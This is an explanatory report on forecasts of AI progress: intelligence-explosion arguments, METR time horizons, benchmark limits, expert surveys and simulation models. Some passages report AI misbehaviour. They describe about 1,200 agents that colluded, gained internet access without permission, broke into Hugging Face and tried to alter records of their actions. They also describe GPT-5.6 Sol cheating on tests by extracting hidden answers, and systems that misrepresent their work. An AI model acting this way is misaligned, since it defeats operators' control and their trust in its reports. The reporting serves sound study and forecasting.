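A company that could turn its data centre into millions of researchers would increase its research by far more than 32 percent. The model doesn't include this possibility. It also omits the feedback from research to AI, so it cannot produce an explosion, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. They say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

The 0.61 percent is therefore no evidence against an intelligence explosion. Korinek co-wrote both the paper by Chan and colleagues and a July 2026 study, with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, that does include the feedback. According to Chan and colleagues, that study found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. But this shows only that an explosion is possible under certain conditions.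 Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or how much they would slow down the rest.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

To find better algorithms, AI researchers have to run experiments, which use the same kind of chips that would run the AI workers. A count of AI workers based on using every chip to run them therefore leaves no chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of its models.

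Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and adds AI workers until it has 5 million, but keeps the same amount of computing power for experiments. Each worker then has a thousandth of the computing power a researcher has today. The workers could choose their experiments more carefully and waste fewer, but that probably wouldn't fully make up for the thousandfold reduction.

How serious this is depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models. If a test on a small model reliably shows what will work on a big one, the workers can get a lot done with few chips. Chan and colleagues concede that if each test has to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other techniques stop working at larger scale. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu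 tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. This uncertainty is the biggest gap in the case for an explosion, and AI companies could do much to close it by publishing data on their experiments.

An explosion could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. If training a model involves two kinds of computation, each using half of the chips, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the computation needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. The whole process is then only about twice as efficient. Progress would look very fast for a while and then depend on the half that AI had not improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

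Training time could also limit progress, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a year's progress would take five weeks, less than half the length of one such run. That pace is possible only if developers train models much faster or get most of their gains by improving existing ones. They can do this to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

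Data is a smaller problem for AI research than for most fields. The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems already learn by making many attempts and seeing which work. Much of AI research is similar, because a computer can measure whether a change made a model faster or more accurate, without the months of waiting that an experiment in biology can require.

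Money could loosen some of these limits. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips for running both AI workers and experiments. This feedback loop is already operating, but it is slower than software feedback because the chips and data centres have to be built.

### What would change outside the laboratory

Amodei argues that a country of geniuses would not transform the world in days. He lists limits that intelligence cannot easily overcome: slow experiments on living cells, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of them over time. It might, for example, develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

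His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for over half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He observes that a small number of people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

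This is good evidence that biologists overlook valuable ideas. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold increase, because recognising a missed opportunity afterwards is much easier than picking it out from thousands of ideas that would have failed. New treatments would also arrive more slowly than new discoveries, since human trials often take years, as Amodei acknowledges.

AI might also become superhuman at a few things and remain ordinary at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful in the economy. An explosion needs only the narrow ones. A company's algorithms could improve very quickly while the AI it sells to hospitals and law firms kept improving at its usual pace, perhaps because those fields offer less data to learn from. So millions of AI researchers would not necessarily cause the mass unemployment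 of the previous scenario.

The dangers that Chan and colleagues describe come mostly from some things speeding up more than others. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security, where both attack and defence are digital.

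Speed would also make it harder to supervise the AI doing the research. Flawed systems that train their successors could pass on their flaws, and people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice. Chan and colleagues cite an incident from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents security tests to complete separately. The agents set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident shows that copies of an AI system can work together when their operators intend to keep them apart, though it did not involve AI research and does not show that an explosion is near. A company running millions of copies would have far more to monitor.

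The last danger Chan and colleagues describe is political. A government or company with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Chan and colleagues add that slow laboratories, supply chains and regulation could soften all of these effects, and that AI could help with safety research too, but they cannot say how much any of this would help.

### The evidence of 2026

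AI companies say that their systems already do much of AI development. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development under only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early that year. Google and OpenAI also say they use AI in almost all of their technical work.

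Anthropic reported both of its figures itself, and for the second it used its own models to rate the work. The figures measure who does the work rather than how fast research advances. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the researcher could do at most 1.67 times as much research (1 ÷ 0.6), because the other 60 percent would take as long as before. A company can therefore automate most of its programming and still speed up its research only moderately.

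Some evidence suggests that AI can do more than write code. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. An automated system also generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. These are individual successes, and Chan and colleagues also report failures. The systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

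Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents launched. If these gains compound, a model ten points better would make researchers about 2.4 times as productive, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require about four times.

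So an acceleration that could continue without more people or chips had probably not begun by September 2026. The 9 percent relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not reflect the progress of research as a whole, and the 15 percent depends on the same uncertain growth rates as r. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect has been getting stronger and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite an earlier version of this work, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations.

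The sources are connected in other ways. Whitfill co-wrote both the estimates of r and the paper on the threshold, and the September paper has several authors who work for companies trying to automate AI research. Those companies benefit if investors believe they are close to succeeding. But the paper also calls for mandatory reporting and outside audits, which would expose exaggerated claims.

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, that share would pass 50 percent early in 2027 if it kept rising by about five percentage points a month. However, Anthropic would be measuring its own work, and each company can define automation differently.

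It would be useful to know how many AI researchers are already at work. Companies could publish how much computing power they use to run AI for their own research, so that outsiders could calculate the number from real data. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on that computing use and found none.

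## How is the pace of AI progress projected from measured trends?

Outsiders have no public data on how many AI researchers are already at work, so they mostly judge the pace of progress by testing finished models and extrapolating from the results. Many of these projections are based on the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person does, and its horizon is not the time it can work unattended.

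### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR had no usable human times, its researchers estimated the length.

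Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often at longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

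The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons matters to anyone who needs dependable work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out the gap. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50 percent horizon is about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is a little over one hour.

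A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR finds the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. For example, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in early 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, 3,300 times as long. That is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. The line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust the line's slope more than any single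 model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but leave the slope about the same.

### One projection, three answers

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a time horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a new employee does.

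Take a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 as an illustrative starting point. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 167 hours | Date reached | Horizon in March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | January 2027 | about 81,000 hours (40 working years) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 13.5 months | spring 2027 | about 8,200 hours (4 working years) |
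| 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months | early 2028 | about 565 hours (3.4 working months) |

The three doubling times in the table are close to estimates fitted to the same data, and almost the only difference between them is the year the fit starts. METR (2026) published these estimates in January 2026, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days (which METR rounds to seven months) for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

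The choice of starting year also decides which result people call extreme. A month-long horizon in January 2027 would look like a sharp acceleration to someone who starts the line in 2019, while reaching it in early 2028 would look like a severe slowdown to someone who starts in 2024. The two lines reach 167 hours, or about a month of work, only about 14 months apart, but by March 2029 the 2019 line is at a few months of work and the 2024 line is at an entire career.

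The longest window has the most models, but it gives weight to a period when developers built AI differently. The shortest has so few models that METR published no confidence interval for its doubling time. The middle window, which starts in 2023, has an interval of 107 to 161 days and looks like the best single choice, though a planner would be unwise to drop the other two. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks. Switching to the larger set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent.

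Journalists tend to leave out the period used to fit the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives the doubling time as four months without stating the period. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, is more careful. It extends one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and describes the resulting dates as extrapolations that assume the trend continues. It also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. This is sensible because those values are unreliable, but removing the highest results can make the fitted trend somewhat too slow.

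### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark, or standard test, is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer measures the differences between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release. METR, for example, anticipated this problem with its own tasks but could not keep ahead of it. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

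To estimate a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. No task in its January set takes more than 30 hours, so METR has very little data to fit the far end of the curve for the best models. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

In March, METR (2026) examined how much this matters. It had recently corrected a mistake in its statistical model that made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling and moves a projected date by only one to two months.

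Other choices change the estimates more. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Errors in task lengths could also inflate the horizon, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. One rough adjustment for this would lower the figure by 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure how large the adjustment should be. Most of these alternatives shorten the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so they would also flatten the trend a little.

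Better performance can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The top is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more doublings than it takes to get from 16 hours to 167. Within two months, Cotra's trend-based guess for the end of 2026 seemed much too low, so wide error bars are no reason to assume that progress is slower than it looks. Still, one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

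The worst case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The results depend on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
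|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

By the last method, AI had passed the month-long mark by June 2026. By the standard rule, it was still 3.9 doublings away, which would take 11 months at the fastest of the three rates and 27 at the slowest. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. But counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the task without it.

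### Are all doublings equally hard?

A straight line on METR's chart also assumes that each doubling represents a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

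Nguyen and Fithian still found the trend when they plotted their estimates of the systems' underlying ability. After rescaling, their chart was almost identical to METR's. But they point out that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than the current ones. If it flattened between 16 and 167 hours, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, models could move through that range quickly without improving very much. If it rose more steeply, the trend would slow instead.

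### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on a single set of tasks. Like METR's measure, it is based on item-response theory, a set of methods used in school examinations to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. If enough pupils sit two different papers, an examiner can work out which paper was harder and compare pupils who sat only one. Similarly, a new benchmark can replace a saturated one if some models have been tested on both.

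The index's disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that it has no unit people can readily interpret. Ten extra points do not correspond to any particular number of hours or kind of work, so nobody can extend the index to "a month of work" without first linking it to something else.

The index can still show changes of pace. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic, which included results on the company's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

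This is the clearest recent evidence of acceleration from any of these measures, but it concerns a single company, and the faster growth could partly reflect Anthropic catching up with or overtaking its rivals. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a point is equally hard to gain anywhere on the scale, and a similar assumption failed for METR's horizons between two and 30 minutes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions about the causes.

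### Computing power and money

Other forecasters extrapolate trends in the inputs to AI, especially the amount of computation used to train models. Sarma and colleagues think these trends are informative about the near future because they result from hardware economics and large investments. Data centres under construction also give some idea of what developers will be able to train next year.

Extrapolating an exponential trend in training compute can be badly misleading. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez, which found that the computing power used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Eight more years at that rate would have been 28 doublings, an increase of about 300 million times. If a large training run cost $1 million in 2018 and chips have since become ten times cheaper for the same work, a run in 2026 at that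 rate would cost about $30 trillion, roughly what the entire US economy produces in a year.

Cunningham and colleagues reported that the total stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Even this rate cannot last very long. In five years the stock would be almost 400 times as large. If chips became ten times as energy-efficient by then, a fleet that used 20 gigawatts at the start would need nearly 800, well above the average electricity use of the United States. Developers would probably run short of power stations, grid connections and chip factories before that point, and perhaps of willing investors.

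These limits matter more for the 2030s than for next year. A few more doublings of the chip stock are physically possible, so the limits give little reason to doubt a month-long horizon in 2027, but they are a strong argument against extending the 89-day line to 2029. Computing power also does not explain every change of pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributes most of that acceleration to the company's use of AI.

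### From benchmark to economy

A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot do everything an employee does in two days. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Models do worse on tasks that Kwa and colleagues rated "messier", for example because the situation keeps changing or feedback is unclear, but their performance on these tasks has improved at a similar rate.

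The people whose times set the task lengths were also new to the tasks. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour result under METR's standard rule would correspond to about 40 minutes to a little over two hours of work by an experienced insider.

Figures from inside OpenAI fit that estimate surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports the estimated success of AI agents at the company's own research tasks:

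| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through each pair of results gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, well within the range of METR's trends. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough calculations from two points each, and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range of the data. They suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks they sometimes complete, but that the length of task people can safely leave to them has grown little.

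The writer Ramez Naam argues from data like these, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR-style projections greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. He is right that the projections are too high, and the calculation above supports him on reliable work. At 50 percent success, though, OpenAI's figures show rapid growth from a lower starting point. With a five-month doubling time, a horizon one-eighth as long delays a given milestone by 15 months, which matters much more to someone planning for 2027 than to someone planning for 2035.

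Success also varies greatly within one job. OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code to run finished models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results on public models, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where they needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

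In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a longer horizon mainly affects one of several inputs, the share of tasks that AI can do. Software engineers could therefore see AI's horizon grow tenfold while GDP hardly changed.

### Why the trend could bend

Kwa and colleagues expect training for multi-step work, and eventually the automation of AI research, to shorten the doubling time. The trend would also have to steepen before an AI system could do any task a person can, however long, because such a system would have an infinite time horizon and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This argument does not establish whether or when such a system will arrive.

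Error correction is a plausible reason that AI agents can complete longer tasks. If an agent has a fixed chance of ruining its work in each hour, halving that chance doubles the length of task it can complete. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can complete even longer tasks, because an early error no longer has to ruin the work. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence of this in failed attempts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while o1, a 2024 model, had done so in two of 32.

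The case for a slowdown is that part of the acceleration since 2024 may have been a one-time gain. Much of it may have come from developers greatly expanding reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A method's share of the computing budget can rise from 1 percent to 50 percent only once. After that, the computing used for the method can grow only as fast as the whole budget, which is limited by money and electricity.

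Reinforcement learning may also work less well for longer tasks. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but a company may need months to learn whether a new research direction was good. Each month of training on such work would therefore provide far less feedback. Developers could partly avoid this problem by breaking long projects into shorter steps that a program can check, though choosing the steps is often the hard part.

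METR has found no sign of a slowdown in the time horizons it measures. It chose not to fit an S-shaped curve to them because the early part of such a curve looks like steady exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The measurements are therefore unlikely to reveal a ceiling until progress has already begun to slow.

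## What do surveys, forecasting platforms and simulation models add, and how accurate have they been?

METR's trend lines can give a date for AI that completes a month-long task, but not for the automation of every job. Researchers estimate when events like that will happen by surveying experts, pooling many people's guesses on a website, or simulating the chain of causes from investment to automation. The latest central estimates from these methods range from 2027 to 2098.

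### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its fourth survey, which the organisers ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. They wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

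Respondents estimate the date by which an event is 50 percent likely to have happened. In one version of the question, the event is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In another, it is "full automation of labour", meaning that machines can do every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
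| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2024 it was 56 years later. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because respondents were asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Perhaps people think of things computers already do when they read "task", but of jobs like nursing and judging when they read "occupation".

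The date for occupations also moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that respondents have no firm view. AI Impacts' main charts used to show only the answers about tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data, combines both questions and shows how widely individuals disagree. This is an improvement, but averaging two contradictory answers does not reveal which one people believe.

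Researchers also give some weight to dates much earlier than the median. In 2023 they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so their forecast already included an extreme scenario. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent because some respondents gave much higher figures.

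The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Staff at these companies might answer very differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, also found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join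 such a company. Surveying more of them would give earlier dates, which would not necessarily be more accurate.

### Expert panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human.

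According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The "if" makes a difference. An 80 percent chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2050 in that case, make only a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050:

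0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For the experts' overall chance of AGI to be 50 percent, their conditional chance must be 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Their conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so it would reach 62.5 percent in about 2057. The year 2050 is therefore about seven years too early to quote as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not.

The institute also worked with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and elsewhere on a survey about growth and jobs. From October 2025 to February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the moderate scenario, it can complete five-day coding tasks and run partly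 autonomous laboratories. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people.

The probabilities in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the growth rates from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and most of the labour force figures from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*:

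| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2030 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

When the economists forecast growth without a scenario, the median was 2.5 percent. The three scenarios give almost the same figure:

(0.39 × 2.0) + (0.47 × 2.8) + (0.14 × 3.5) ≈ 2.6

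Without the rapid scenario, the other two would average 2.4 percent, so a one-in-seven chance of AI that outperforms every software engineer adds less than 0.2 points to the forecast. Someone who saw only the 2.5 percent would not know that the economists had considered the rapid scenario.

The economists forecast much smaller economic effects from very powerful AI than Korinek and colleagues model in their extreme scenario. In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 is 25 percent larger than in their unconditional forecast. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent above its no-AI path by 2030, even though AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work. The economists forecast unemployment of about 6 percent in the rapid scenario, roughly half the 11.9 percent in Korinek and colleagues' model.

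Their written reasons are mostly about delay. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars would slow growth anyway. These are good reasons to expect less than 32 percent by 2030, but weaker reasons to expect so little by 2050, when most of the delays would be over. The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent a year for growth in 2050.

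Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic staff and US workers who think AI will do more of their own job also expect more unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore disagree about unemployment largely because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Economists, by contrast, can agree with AI experts about capabilities and still doubt that those capabilities will change much.

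### Metaculus

Anyone can use the website Metaculus to forecast when an event will meet published conditions. The site combines the forecasts and scores them against the outcome. People can update their forecasts at any time, so the combined dates respond to news much faster than a survey that takes 21 months to appear.

Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. They also report that by 2025, forecasts on forecasting platforms put AGI within five years, or around 2030. If both figures refer to the same question, the median then moved from about 2030 to about 2033. Estimates that shift this much are a useful record of changing opinion, but a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

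Metaculus has a good record on questions it has resolved. AGI is a harder case because nobody will know for years who was right, so forecasters have little to gain from being careful. The site also has to define AGI by checkable conditions. Sarma and colleagues point out that these conditions are easier to meet than those in most definitions, which makes Metaculus dates earlier than those from surveys.

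### Simulating the path

Simulation models calculate a date for AGI from assumptions about what causes progress. Ajeya Cotra's influential early model, published in 2020, estimated when developers could afford as much computation as a human brain might need, and put AGI at around 2050. Updating the model with more recent data on computing power and algorithms moves that date to about 2030.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The model multiplies the computing power that investment buys by the efficiency of algorithms to get "effective compute", which determines what share of research tasks AI can do. AI's work on those tasks speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. Even partial automation therefore brings full automation sooner. Under many assumptions, AI in the model goes from helping researchers slightly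 to being able to replace them in only a few years.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, includes a similar calculation in a model of the whole economy. In the model, automation raises output, and people decide how much of that output to invest in more chips. The model therefore partly determines investment, and users can see AI's effects on growth as well as the date when AI reaches a given level.

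The AI Futures Project's model begins with an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It then simulates the automation of research judgement and the improvements that follow. It is hard to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The team first based its estimate on METR's time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

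They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive as they would be without it, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, the multiple rises to 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. Productivity is closer to the outcome than a test score is, but the starting figure is uncertain because it is hard to know what engineers would have achieved without AI.

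### From uncertain inputs to an extreme scenario

Since nobody knows the inputs to these models, their makers usually give each one a range, draw values at random, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. The result is a spread of dates instead of a single one. A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that effective compute has to grow tenfold either two, four or eight more times before AI can do all AI research, and that the number of tenfold increases per year is 0.5, 1 or 2. These are the waiting times:

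| Tenfold increases needed | 0.5 a year | 1 a year | 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 8 | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median wait is four years, and there is an 11 percent chance that it is only one year. The one-year case can serve as an extreme scenario because its probability is explicit, and so are the two conditions it requires, a small gap and fast growth.

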